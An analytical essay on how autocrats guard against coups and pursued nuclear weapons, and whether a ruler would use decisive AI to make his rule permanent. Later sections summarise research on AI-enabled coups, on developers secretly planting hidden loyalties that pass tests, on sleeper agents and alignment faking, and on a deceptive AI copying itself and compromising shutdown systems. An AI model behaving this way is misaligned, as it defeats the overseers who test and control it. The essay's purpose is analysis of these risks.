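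The results show which rulers seek the bomb more clearly than they show why. They don't distinguish a ruler who fears invasion from one who wants glory or one whom nobody can stop. Fuhrmann (2015) offers another explanation, that leaders who once fought as rebels are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons. The two explanations overlap, since a successful rebel may go on to rule personally, as Mao did.

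### Making up for a weak army

In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (2015), Brown, Fariss and McMahon test a broader version of the same idea. Coup-proofing makes an army fight worse, so a ruler gets less protection for each extra dollar spent on the army. A ruler facing a foreign threat should therefore look for substitutes, such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and foreign allies. The paper finds support for these predictions in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001. It measures coup-proofing partly by the effective number of ground forces and partly by whether an ethnic minority dominates the regime.

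One of their estimates puts the chance of possessing nuclear weapons at 98.4% for a minority regime and 42.6% for other states. Only about ten states had nuclear weapons at any time in those years, so these figures can't describe ordinary countries and presumably apply to a hypothetical state with many other reasons to have the bomb. South Africa under white rule is the obvious example of a nuclear-armed minority regime, so a single country may account for much of the gap.

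The causation could in principle run the other way, if a state needed extra forces to look after its new weapons. Brown and colleagues reply that their index counts only ground combat troops, and that few of them have anything to do with such weapons. This is a good answer for the index, but a third cause, such as a ruler who is unusually fearful of everyone, could still explain both the extra forces and the weapons.

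In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein feared that expanding his regular forces to fight Iran would endanger him at home, and his government used chemical weapons to support the troops it had.

The evidence on allies is less clear. McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, find that coup-proofing makes an alliance less likely when the potential ally is under serious threat, because a coup-proofed army would do little to help defend it. When the coup-proofed regime faces a serious threat, it has to offer more concessions to get an alliance. A ruler may therefore have the least to offer allies when he most wants them. Brown and colleagues also cite Hillel Frisch's argument that the causation runs the other way, because a ruler with a great-power protector can risk dividing his army. Both effects could occur in the same country at different times.

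### Stalin's bomb and the secret police

Stalin allowed Soviet nuclear research to resume in September 1942, but he gave it high priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he created a Special Committee to run the project. Its chairman was Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the police, as Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Stalin had already transferred uranium mining from the ministry for non-ferrous metals to Beria's security ministry, the NKVD, in December 1944.

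Stalin would have had good reason to put Beria in charge of the atomic project even if he had trusted his generals completely, because the project needed workers and the NKVD had prisoners. Even rich ore was only about 0.1% uranium, so prisoners had to dig at least a thousand tonnes of ore for each tonne of metal. By the late 1940s hundreds of thousands of people worked at the atomic sites, including many prisoners on the building crews. The choice could also look like coup-proofing, because it put the country's most powerful weapon in the hands of the secret police instead of the army.

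It is less clear who kept the finished weapons. FAS's *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* says that a body directly under the government, outside the defence ministry, ran development, production and delivery to the armed forces until 1953. However, FAS's *12th Main Directorate* reports that after the first Soviet test in 1949, this body merged with a defence ministry department to form a new directorate, which handled storage and operation. An informant told the CIA (1963) that the KGB, the NKVD's successor, guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads by rail to the units that would use them. The secret police therefore probably kept some control over the weapons for many years, while the army's role in managing them grew.

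A ruler may keep nuclear bombs away from soldiers for reasons other than fear of a coup. In the United States, a civilian agency still held all but a few dozen of roughly 1,000 nuclear bombs in 1953. By 1961 the armed forces controlled about 90% of a stockpile of some 18,000. American leaders had little reason to expect a coup, but they hesitated to hand over such a destructive weapon.

Stalin wanted the bomb for use against foreign rivals. He had destroyed his domestic rivals in the purges of the 1930s, so the bomb could add little to his safety at home. In public he played down the American nuclear monopoly. According to PBS, he told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

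When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of the interior ministry. Nikita Khrushchev and other Soviet leaders feared that he would use the secret police to seize full power, according to the Nuclear Museum. His police could arrest them one by one. Beria also ran the nuclear programme, but that did not protect him. In June his colleagues had army officers arrest him, and he was shot that December.

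Later Soviet leaders shared control of the weapons with the military. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that the supreme commander could order a launch only after the early-warning system had signalled an attack. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order staff at the central command post to create that signal manually. The military leadership could therefore stop the ruler from launching a first strike alone.

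Soviet engineers also designed a backup system, Perimeter, which would send launch orders from rockets in flight if other communications failed. In the original plan, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would launch a retaliatory strike automatically unless someone stopped it in time. The Soviet Union apparently never deployed that version, because of the danger that nobody would be able to stop it.

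This account depends on a few unclassified reports, but it suggests that autocrats will sometimes keep people in the chain of command when they could remove them. It is only weak evidence of how a personal dictator would behave, because by the time these systems existed, senior party colleagues could restrain the Soviet leader, and refusing to start a nuclear war would not have helped a general overthrow him.

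### Why Iraq and Libya failed

Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi each sought nuclear weapons for decades, and neither got them. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes their failure to the way they had weakened their own states. Saddam fragmented the state into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled most of its institutions. Both methods helped a ruler keep power, but they made it hard to manage a complicated technical project.

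Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, in War on the Rocks, describes the problems in Libya's nuclear program. Libya had too few scientists, so the regime could not easily dismiss those who stayed away from work. It hired foreigners, including Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between Egypt and Libya in 1977. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared that the unstable electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the research reactor's pipes. Libyan scientists tried throughout the 1980s to make centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but produced nothing.

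Iraq had more talent but also more infighting. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor complex in June 1981, which made Saddam more determined to get the bomb. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. But Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran that agency, and Saddam put him in charge of the whole programme.

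Kamil improved matters partly by ignoring Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and buying equipment from Germany and elsewhere. But in the autumn of 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was about to have a bomb. Even a son-in-law proved a risky choice, since Kamil fled to Jordan in 1995.

Way and Weeks are right that scientists cannot easily carry out a coup, but they can still mislead a ruler who depends on them. Saddam's officers hid their losses in the war with Iran from him, and his scientists hid their delays. He knew nothing about nuclear physics, so he was probably even less able to check the scientists' reports than the officers'.

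Personal rule alone did not doom a nuclear programme. Stalin was as dominant as Saddam, but he had a working bureaucracy and an enormous supply of forced labour. Kirkus Reviews quotes Holloway's judgement that the Soviet system could mobilise resources "on a massive scale" for a top priority. Braut-Hegghammer argues that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi gave the bomb that priority, according to a summary of a 2017 seminar by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes both men as ambivalent about nuclear weapons and more concerned with preserving their regimes' ideology.

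Saddam's priorities explain Iraq's failure to build a bomb better than its weak institutions do. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on the Gulf War. If so, even a badly divided state could have built a bomb given time, and Saddam lost his chance because he started a war before the weapon that might have protected him was ready.

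Gaddafi abandoned his nuclear weapons programme in late 2003 and lost power in 2011. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* points out that two dictators who had ended their programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, which may give other autocrats a more personal interest in the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that foreign states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. But Gaddafi also faced a large rebellion. Although a bomb might have kept foreign aircraft away, it would not have made his soldiers fight or helped him identify those about to desert.

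### North Korea's bomb and the Kims' security

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. According to Way and Weeks, it had sped up its work after watching the Americans overthrow Saddam. They cite an estimate that the programme later cost about $700 million a year, nearly 2% of the country's output. That is close to the share the average country spent on its entire armed forces in 2008. The regime had also spent heavily on nuclear weapons in the 1990s, while many North Koreans were starving.

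North Korea's nuclear weapons mainly protect the Kim family from foreign governments. An invader would risk a nuclear strike, and even a covert attempt to bring down the regime could leave warheads in unknown hands. A 2022 law gives Kim Jong-un sole command of the nuclear forces and calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. This threat is presumably meant to deter the kind of air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026.

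The programme also helps the regime at home. Way and Weeks cite an argument by Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind that nuclear weapons help the Kims keep the army's support. On this view, the weapons are partly a reward for soldiers, so a weapon acquired to deter foreign enemies can also help protect a ruler from his own army.

Even with nuclear weapons, the Kims still rely on the regime's older methods, such as secret police, informers and prison camps. Kim Jong-un purged his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, in December 2013, more than seven years after the first nuclear test. If nuclear weapons had made Kim feel safe from his own elite, he would have had less reason to purge Jang. Nuclear weapons don't deter a general plotting against Kim in Pyongyang, because Kim could not use one there without destroying his own capital.

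### Where the comparison fails

Stalin and the Kims wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deal with foreign states. This is only weak evidence that an autocrat would also use decisive AI against foreign states first, because nuclear weapons are almost useless at home. A ruler cannot use one to police a city, find a disloyal colonel or guard a palace. The focus on foreign threats is therefore little evidence of which enemies these rulers feared most.

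Chemical weapons provide a slightly better test, because a ruler can use them against foreign enemies or his own people. Gregory Koblentz argues that scholars have focused too much on foreign threats as the motive for acquiring chemical and biological weapons. In an abstract reprinted in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), he points to Syria as evidence that governments lacking legitimacy may use these weapons to repress their own people. Saddam used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and later against Iraqi Kurds. That fits Talmadge's view that rulers respond to the most pressing threat, at home or abroad. It also shows that some autocrats will use an unconventional weapon against their own population when it suits the purpose.

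A nuclear-armed ruler still needs human guards, so he still faces the guardianship dilemma. AI might do all the domestic jobs that a bomb cannot, including guarding the ruler, so a ruler with enough reliable machines might no longer face that dilemma.

A ruler could also introduce AI in small steps, first to read reports and later to command patrols, whereas a nuclear weapon is hard to use without causing a catastrophe. He could see whether an AI system worked, which Saddam could never do with a half-built bomb. But he would find it much harder to check whether the system would obey him or the engineers who trained it. This would give him a reason to put someone he trusted in charge of the project, as Stalin and Saddam did, but he would then have reason to worry about that person's loyalty.

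The comparison is also limited because the only state ever to hold a nuclear monopoly was a democracy, the United States, from 1945 to 1949. It did not use the monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the monopoly did not make Stalin give way. If anything, according to PBS, it made him more stubborn.

The United States may have held back during its four-year nuclear monopoly because of democratic politics or because of the weapon's limits. The early stockpile was small, and bombing Soviet cities would not necessarily have removed the Soviet army from eastern Europe. A dictator in President Truman's position might have done much the same if these limits were the main reason, but he might have tried to disarm every rival while he still could if politics mattered more. There is not enough evidence from those four years to tell which explanation is right, and the monopoly gave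 the United States a smaller advantage than decisive AI would give its holder.

The Soviet test also came at least five years before Western planners expected it. Every autocrat who has obtained nuclear weapons, starting with Stalin, has faced at least one rival who already had them, so none has had the chance to decide how to use a nuclear monopoly.

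## Would an autocracy use decisive AI first to make its rule permanent?

Nuclear weapons cannot guard a palace or arrest an officer, so rulers who acquired them still depended on armed men. AI that could do both might end that dependence. Several writers on AI expect that an autocrat with such AI could make his rule impossible to challenge.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave an influential version of this argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He describes a dictator with superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. The dictator could use millions of robots to police the population, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could make repressive governments extremely hard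 to overthrow, and that this may be the default outcome in China.

Three works from Forethought, a research organisation, go into more detail. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could keep an institution and its goals stable for millions of years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how one person or a small group could seize a state. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, examines what could make the results last.

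Most of these claims are about what AI would make possible. Finnveden and colleagues say explicitly that they are mostly arguing about feasibility, not likelihood. Aschenbrenner puts foreign conquest beside control at home, and admits to not knowing the intentions of China's leaders. Amodei also combines the two dangers without saying which would come first. The forecast that an autocracy would begin by making its rule permanent therefore goes further than these arguments do. It needs six premises:

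1. AI can do the work of the soldiers, police and officials who now keep a ruler in office.
2. The ruler can replace these people before they remove him.
3. The machines obey him and go on obeying him.
4. The arrangement can last indefinitely.
5. The ruler wants permanent rule, as the long record of coup-proofing seems to suggest.
6. He pursues it before anything else.

The forecast could be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If every premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the forecast would have a 26% chance.

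### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that security forces restrain a government in two ways. If it antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do, as Syria's army did in 2024. They can also refuse particular orders. Amodei adds that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an autocracy which used AI instead would not have those limits.

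Davidson and colleagues describe AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, public administration and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They estimate that if this AI were as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They also cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1. Even at $1 an hour, a robot on duty around the clock would cost about $720 a month. Farhan al-Khouli, the Syrian conscript who walked away from his post in 2024, earned $40 a month. A poor autocracy that used robots would therefore be paying extra for obedience, since human soldiers would still be cheaper.

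A ruler could protect himself from coups without replacing his whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A few battalions of reliable machines near the palace might likewise be enough to defeat most coups, which Quinlivan says is the purpose of a parallel military. Saddam Hussein and the Assads had to arm outsiders because their own communities were too small to fill such forces, but a ruler with robot factories could have a large guard without recruiting from any community.

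A ruler also depends on officials to collect taxes and run ministries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI officials, if the ruler really controlled them, would not take bribes or build their own followings. If AI also did most of the country's work, the state could fund itself from the profits, much as some oil states do from oil, and would need its citizens' cooperation less. Strikes would then be much less effective. Davidson and colleagues think a ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI.

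No army has yet replaced its infantry in this way, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war were not yet fully autonomous. But the argument doesn't depend on abilities that only humans could have, and AI that couldn't overcome opposition at home wouldn't be decisive. The first premise is therefore nearly true by definition, although a ruler might have decisive software for some time before he had enough robots.

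A ruler might also automate his forces without planning to rule for ever. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt military AI to keep up with other states. A general staff that buys autonomous drones to use against a neighbour also reduces the number of soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who was worried only about the neighbour could therefore become almost impossible to remove.

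### Guards who see it coming

A guard commander who expects machines to replace him has a reason to act against the ruler while he still can. In Sudduth's model, officers tolerate a purge if their position later would be no worse than it is now. Complete replacement by machines doesn't meet that condition, because it can only make their position worse.

Suppose a coup by the commander would succeed 40% of the time today, but only 5% of the time once machines patrol the palace. If he values power at 1 and failure at 0, a coup is worth 0.40 to him now and 0.05 later. The ruler could offer him a pension worth more than 0.40. But the commander would have to trust the ruler to keep paying once he was no longer dangerous, and the deputies in Egorov and Sonin's model have good reason to doubt such promises. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely after a ruler created a new force, which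 is consistent with commanders acting before their chances fall, though the link may not be causal.

The ruler can reduce this danger by automating in stages, starting with supply convoys and border patrols, so that no single step alarms enough officers at once to threaten him. He can also use AI to watch the officers before he uses it to replace them. A war would give him a publicly acceptable reason to hurry, and Davidson and colleagues expect new military systems to receive less scrutiny in a crisis. If AI progress were very fast, the guards might have only months to understand what was happening and organise against it.

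The guards would have the best chance of resisting replacement by machines if it were slow and obvious. They might also demand to run the machines themselves, as a force as powerful as Iran's Revolutionary Guards probably could. If the ruler agreed, he would strengthen the people he was trying to replace.

### Engineers as the new guards

Someone has to train the AI, maintain it and control access to it. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He is worried about the danger to the public, but the ruler should also worry if anyone else has that control.

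Human armies protect a ruler partly because plotters have to recruit. In the earlier example, each officer had a 5% chance of betraying the plot, so plotters who approached ten officers had about a 60% chance of keeping it secret. If two engineers together could redirect the army, one would have to approach only the other, and the chance of secrecy would rise to 95%. An engineer who could do it alone would not have to tell anyone. AI could therefore make coups much easier for the few people who control the software.

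Such a person might not need to act openly. Davidson and colleagues describe how a developer could train an AI system to serve him secretly while it appeared to serve its official owner. He would then use that system to help build the next one and pass on the hidden loyalty. Several generations later, the army might buy a system that had inherited this loyalty and passed every test. The testers could miss it because the developer had much better AI, though detection methods would also be improving. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system undetected, but they expected it to become much easier once AI does most AI research.

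A ruler could put someone he trusted in charge of the AI, as Stalin and Saddam did with their nuclear projects, or he could try counterbalancing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat could also buy from several suppliers, but apply the limit on control to everyone except himself.

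But counterbalancing would be difficult with decisive AI. If one system is far ahead, weaker systems from other suppliers may be unable to check it. The ruler could instead divide the leading project into rival teams, but this might slow it down and, as in Saddam's nuclear programme, encourage the teams to hide their failures.

### Machines that do not obey

In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that subordinates have usually threatened autocrats more than popular revolutions have, and he thinks AI could become such a subordinate. An autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet. An AI that manipulated an American president might still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

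Rulers have traditionally controlled dangerous subordinates with rewards and threats. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to its growing power as democracies are. That view seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because developers can retrain an AI system or shut it down. Either step may work better than a threat, but only if developers notice the problem in time and the system cannot stop them.

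Early experiments suggest that autocrats might not notice if an AI hid its goals from them. Davidson and colleagues mention demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 the team described such deception as still basic and easy to discover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) cites experiments in which language models seemed to pretend that they shared their developers' goals, without being trained to pretend.

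MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a more capable system could keep up the pretence until after its developers had deployed it. By the time anyone found out, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. This would also be a problem for a ruler who hoped to have AI systems watch each other. Counterbalancing relies on guards finding it hard to conspire, but copies with the same hidden goal might work together with almost no need to conspire.

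Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic about control in the long run. They note that developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, which nobody can do with a general, and may learn to read its reasoning directly. AI also need not have the desires for status and survival that make human deputies dangerous. They accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If nobody ever learns how, they argue, the likely alternative to a lasting human regime is rule by AI.

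A ruler's attempt to entrench himself could fail and still leave his subjects with a permanent government. Davidson and colleagues consider a version of this in which AI systems help someone seize power and later take it from him.

Harari's warning might also make a ruler more cautious. Rulers who distrust their own brothers may also distrust a machine they cannot understand, and the Soviet leadership apparently never deployed the fully automatic version of its nuclear launch system. But caution carries its own risk, because every human the ruler keeps in the chain of command could refuse an order. The premise that the AI would obey is probably the weakest of the six, because alignment is still unsolved, and a ruler could easily believe it by mistake.

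### How long is permanent?

If a ruler has the same chance *r* of losing power every year, his chance of still being in office after *n* years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of removal | Still in power after 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If the yearly risk of losing power fell from 5% to 0.5%, most rulers could expect to die in office. A regime would still not be permanent, because its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be below 1%.

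AI that prevented only coups would achieve much less. Coups have ended between a third and a half of autocrats' tenures. If coups account for two percentage points of the 5% yearly risk of losing power, a ruler who eliminated them would still face a risk of 3% a year and have only a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. He would still have to deal with uprisings, foreign attack and his own death.

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. The gain is small because most dictators lose power before they grow old. If a ruler who did not age had a 5% risk of losing power each year, his average reign would be 20 years, but at 0.5% it would be 200 years. The safer a ruler is from other people, the more he would gain from life-extending medicine.

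MacAskill argues that rulers do not need a complete plan for permanence at the start. A government that is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for the next twenty, and then uses those to prepare for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it makes the regime permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

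A small risk that the ruler cannot reduce would prevent this. If something he had not foreseen had a 0.01% chance of ending the regime each year, the regime would have a 50% chance of falling within about 6,900 years.

Finnveden and colleagues examine the main reasons past governments did not last, including foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and describe how AI could deal with each. A regime could store its goals in an AI system that had learned in detail what its founders wanted, and keep copies in many places. For each hard decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original, whose values would have had no chance to change. It could also run many copies and follow the majority's answer.

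If each of five copies has a 1% chance of having drifted from the original goals, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three have drifted is about one in 100,000. But copies of the same AI may share a flaw. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that all five misunderstand their instructions in the same way, that becomes the main danger, and adding copies does not reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and defending a dominant regime solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep the intended values. They add that a regime could avoid situations that might change its values by halting philosophical and even technological progress, though this would make it somewhat less able to survive other dangers.

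Their strongest conclusions assume that the regime already dominates the world. A ruler who controlled only his own country would still have to defend it against its neighbours. MacAskill suggests that he might manage this if technology made defence much easier than attack, but notes that periods when defence had the advantage have always ended so far.

### Whose rule, and whose values?

An autocrat could stay in power much longer without ruling permanently. Permanent rule also need not mean permanent values, since a ruler who lived for a thousand years might change his mind many times. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator could give up power or reconsider his values, though he is less likely to do either if nobody can argue with him. A founder's values could also outlast his rule if AI enforced his instructions long after his death.

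MacAskill cares more about which values persist than about which regime does. A future regime might design the preferences of its AI systems, and perhaps those of its people's children, so that nobody wanted to rebel. It would then need no guards and little surveillance. The history of coup-proofing offers almost no evidence about this possibility, because no ruler has been able to choose what the next generation will want.

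A ruler would want AI that obeyed him personally, while his colleagues would be safer with AI that obeyed the office or the party's rules and could stop him from purging them. In China, for example, AI built to protect the Communist Party might improve regime security while making Xi easier to replace. AI that obeyed only Xi would make him harder to replace but weaken regime security, and might leave nobody in control when he died. An autocracy would therefore not choose permanence as a single actor, because its members would first struggle over what to make permanent. A ruler who already controlled appointments would have a large advantage in that struggle, but his colleagues might have a stronger reason than ever to unite against him.

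### Does coup-proofing show what rulers want?

Selection partly explains why autocrats seem to put so much effort into staying in power, which can look like their deepest wish. The long-serving rulers who are written about most are disproportionately those who guarded themselves well.

Rulers also guard their power partly out of necessity, because a ruler who may lose power any year has to attend to that danger whatever else he wants. Timoneda and colleagues found that rulers, including Gaddafi, concentrated power after failed coups. If danger drives this behaviour, AI that removed the danger might lead a ruler to relax his control.

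On the other hand, Sudduth found that rulers tend to purge when their officers are too weak to retaliate, which suggests that they use safe moments to prevent future threats. Xi has removed most of his top generals although he has no visible rival. This pattern is the best historical evidence that an autocracy would use decisive AI first to make its rule permanent, because such AI would give a ruler a better opportunity to remove future threats than anyone has ever had. Still, the rulers in Sudduth's data knew that their officers would regain strength, whereas a ruler with decisive AI might not expect to face a serious threat again.

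MacAskill's argument about motive relies less on history. He argues that power helps a ruler protect whatever he values, and that he has to keep that power away from people who want something else. He also gives the examples of Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who executed Catholics a few years later. Both queens wanted to settle the country's religion, but Mary's settlement did not outlive her.

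This argument explains why nearly every ruler would want more security, but it is a weaker reason to want permanence. If a ruler cares about the next 30 years, cutting his yearly risk of losing power from 5% to 0.5% raises his chance of keeping it throughout by 65 percentage points. Cutting the risk again to 0.05% adds only another 12 or so. A selfish 70-year-old might stop at 0.5%. He would have a reason to continue if he expected to live for centuries, cared what happened after his death, or could get the further protection with almost no extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues think this last condition is quite possible, because a regime that had already achieved short-term stability might be able to extend it easily.

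The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the fifth premise. Most autocrats would probably use AI to make themselves much safer, and some would go on to seek permanent rule.

### Rivals abroad and the meaning of "first"

Foreign states might be the more urgent problem. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few years, or perhaps only months, could bring complete military dominance. He compares it to the advantage of the American-led coalition that defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. A ruler with such a lead would know that it might not last, and so would his rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind might use force while it still can.

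Suppose a ruler needs a year to deal with either his officers or a foreign rival. In that year, the officers have a 3% chance of removing him, and the rival has a 30% chance of catching up. If the rival catches up, it has a 20% chance of eventually bringing him down. Dealing with the officers first would therefore leave him with a 6% risk from the rival, twice the 3% risk from the officers if he dealt with the rival first. If the rival had only a 5% chance of catching up, the risk from it would be 1%, and he should deal with the officers first.

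This fits Talmadge's theory that rulers respond to the most immediate threat, so the order could vary from one autocracy to another. A ruler who saw what happened to Ali Khamenei in February 2026 might well worry more about foreign missiles than about a coup by his own officers. Amodei points out, however, that several powers could each use AI to repress their own populations even if none could defeat the others. A ruler could then entrench himself at home without winning abroad, though a rival with equally good AI might still bring him down eventually.

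The order in which a ruler pursues his goals also matters less when labour is plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times faster than total human thinking. A ruler with millions of capable AI workers could have some of them plan his security while others designed missile defences or cured diseases.

Some resources would remain scarce. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that slow experiments, human decisions and institutional schedules would hold up progress even if AI did the research. Factories might take months to produce enough robots, and the ruler's time and the number of people he trusted would be limited. "First" is best understood as a claim about who gets these scarce resources. The forecast would gain support if the first robot battalions went to the capital under a commander who reported directly to the ruler, and lose support if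 they went to the border under the defence ministry.

Even this test could be misleading, because the same machines can be used against foreign armies and against a country's own people. Amodei imagines a swarm of drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. A drone brigade stationed at the border could return to the capital in an afternoon.

### Would an elected leader behave differently?

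Presidents and prime ministers also want to stay in office. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. Davidson and colleagues think that AI could help someone seize power even in an established democracy, and Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after China's Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies. (Davidson and colleagues use "coup" more broadly than is usual here, to include a sitting leader who illegally takes more power.)

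Autocrats probably have a stronger motive than elected leaders to make their rule permanent, because losing office can be much worse for them. An elected leader who loses can usually retire safely or run again, whereas Saddam and Gaddafi were killed after losing power. Suppose holding office is worth 1 to both kinds of leader, and losing it leaves the elected one with 0.7 and the autocrat with 0. Cutting the risk of losing office by ten percentage points is then worth 0.03 to the elected leader and 0.10 to the autocrat. MacAskill also expects traits such as narcissism and psychopathy to be unusually common among the people most likely to become world dictators. That is plausible, but elections do not reliably screen out such people either.

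Constraints probably make a bigger difference. Davidson and colleagues argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader who wanted to rule illegally would have to persuade many of them to break the law. AI that let an autocrat stop depending on his guards would also let an elected leader seize power without persuading soldiers. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

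Harari is right that power in the United States is more dispersed, but dispersal may protect people less than it seems to. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that technology can support under any kind of government. It finds that scattered AI systems can contribute to these practices just as centralised ones do, and that they escape oversight because they are scattered. A court can more easily strike down one surveillance programme than fifty small ones that few people know about.

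Democracies still have an advantage because legislators, judges and voters can set rules before decisive AI arrives. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help to oversee autonomous weapons, a power no autocrat would willingly give his parliament. But American companies build the strongest AI, so an elected president may be tempted sooner than Xi to use it to stay in power.

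## What rulers pursue once they are secure

A ruler who had used AI to make himself safe would still have to decide what to do with his power. No ruler has ever been as safe as decisive AI might make him, but a few have defeated their main rivals at home and then governed for years with almost nobody able to stop them. Mohammed bin Salman in Saudi Arabia, Vladimir Putin in Russia and Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union all did this, and they used their power differently.

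### Saudi Arabia before and after 2017

The Saudi royal family used to divide its armed forces among its branches. The family was only about 0.2% of the population when Quinlivan wrote, too small to fill an army but large enough to command several. From the early 1960s Prince Abdullah led the National Guard while his half-brother Sultan ran the defence ministry. Another half-brother, Nayef, took over the interior ministry in 1975, which had its own troops and secret police. Abdullah's son Mutaib later inherited the Guard, and Nayef's son Mohammed bin Nayef inherited the interior ministry. A king who wanted to do something drastic needed these princes' support, because each of them commanded armed men.

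King Salman came to the throne in January 2015 and made his son Mohammed bin Salman, then 29, defence minister. In June 2017 the king made him crown prince in place of Mohammed bin Nayef. A month later the king moved the interior ministry's special forces and domestic intelligence to a new agency that reported to him. In November he dismissed Prince Mutaib as head of the National Guard, and the authorities detained Mutaib and other princes, officials and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. Within five months, through the sitting king's orders rather than a coup, forces that had balanced one another for decades all came to answer to the king and his son.

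| Area | 2015 to June 2017 | After June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Vision 2030, a plan to depend less on oil | Sale of shares in the state oil company, 2019 |
| Social life | Religious police lose the power of arrest | Cinemas reopen and women may drive, 2018 |
| Building | Few large projects of his own | Neom, a new region with a planned cost of $500 billion |
| Foreign policy | Bombing of Yemen, blockade of Qatar | Truce in Yemen, 2022, and restored relations with Iran, 2023 |
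| Repression | 47 people executed in one day, 2016 | Murder of Jamal Khashoggi, 2018, and 81 people executed in one day, 2022 |
| AI | Up to $45 billion pledged to SoftBank's technology fund | A state AI authority, 2019, and the AI company Humain, 2025 |

Mohammed bin Salman had started on most of this before he defeated his rivals, so the victory does not seem to have changed what he wanted. It let him do more of it at once, without needing his cousins' agreement. His age probably mattered too. He became crown prince at 31 and could expect to live to see a new city finished, whereas Abdullah became king at about 80 and Salman at 79.

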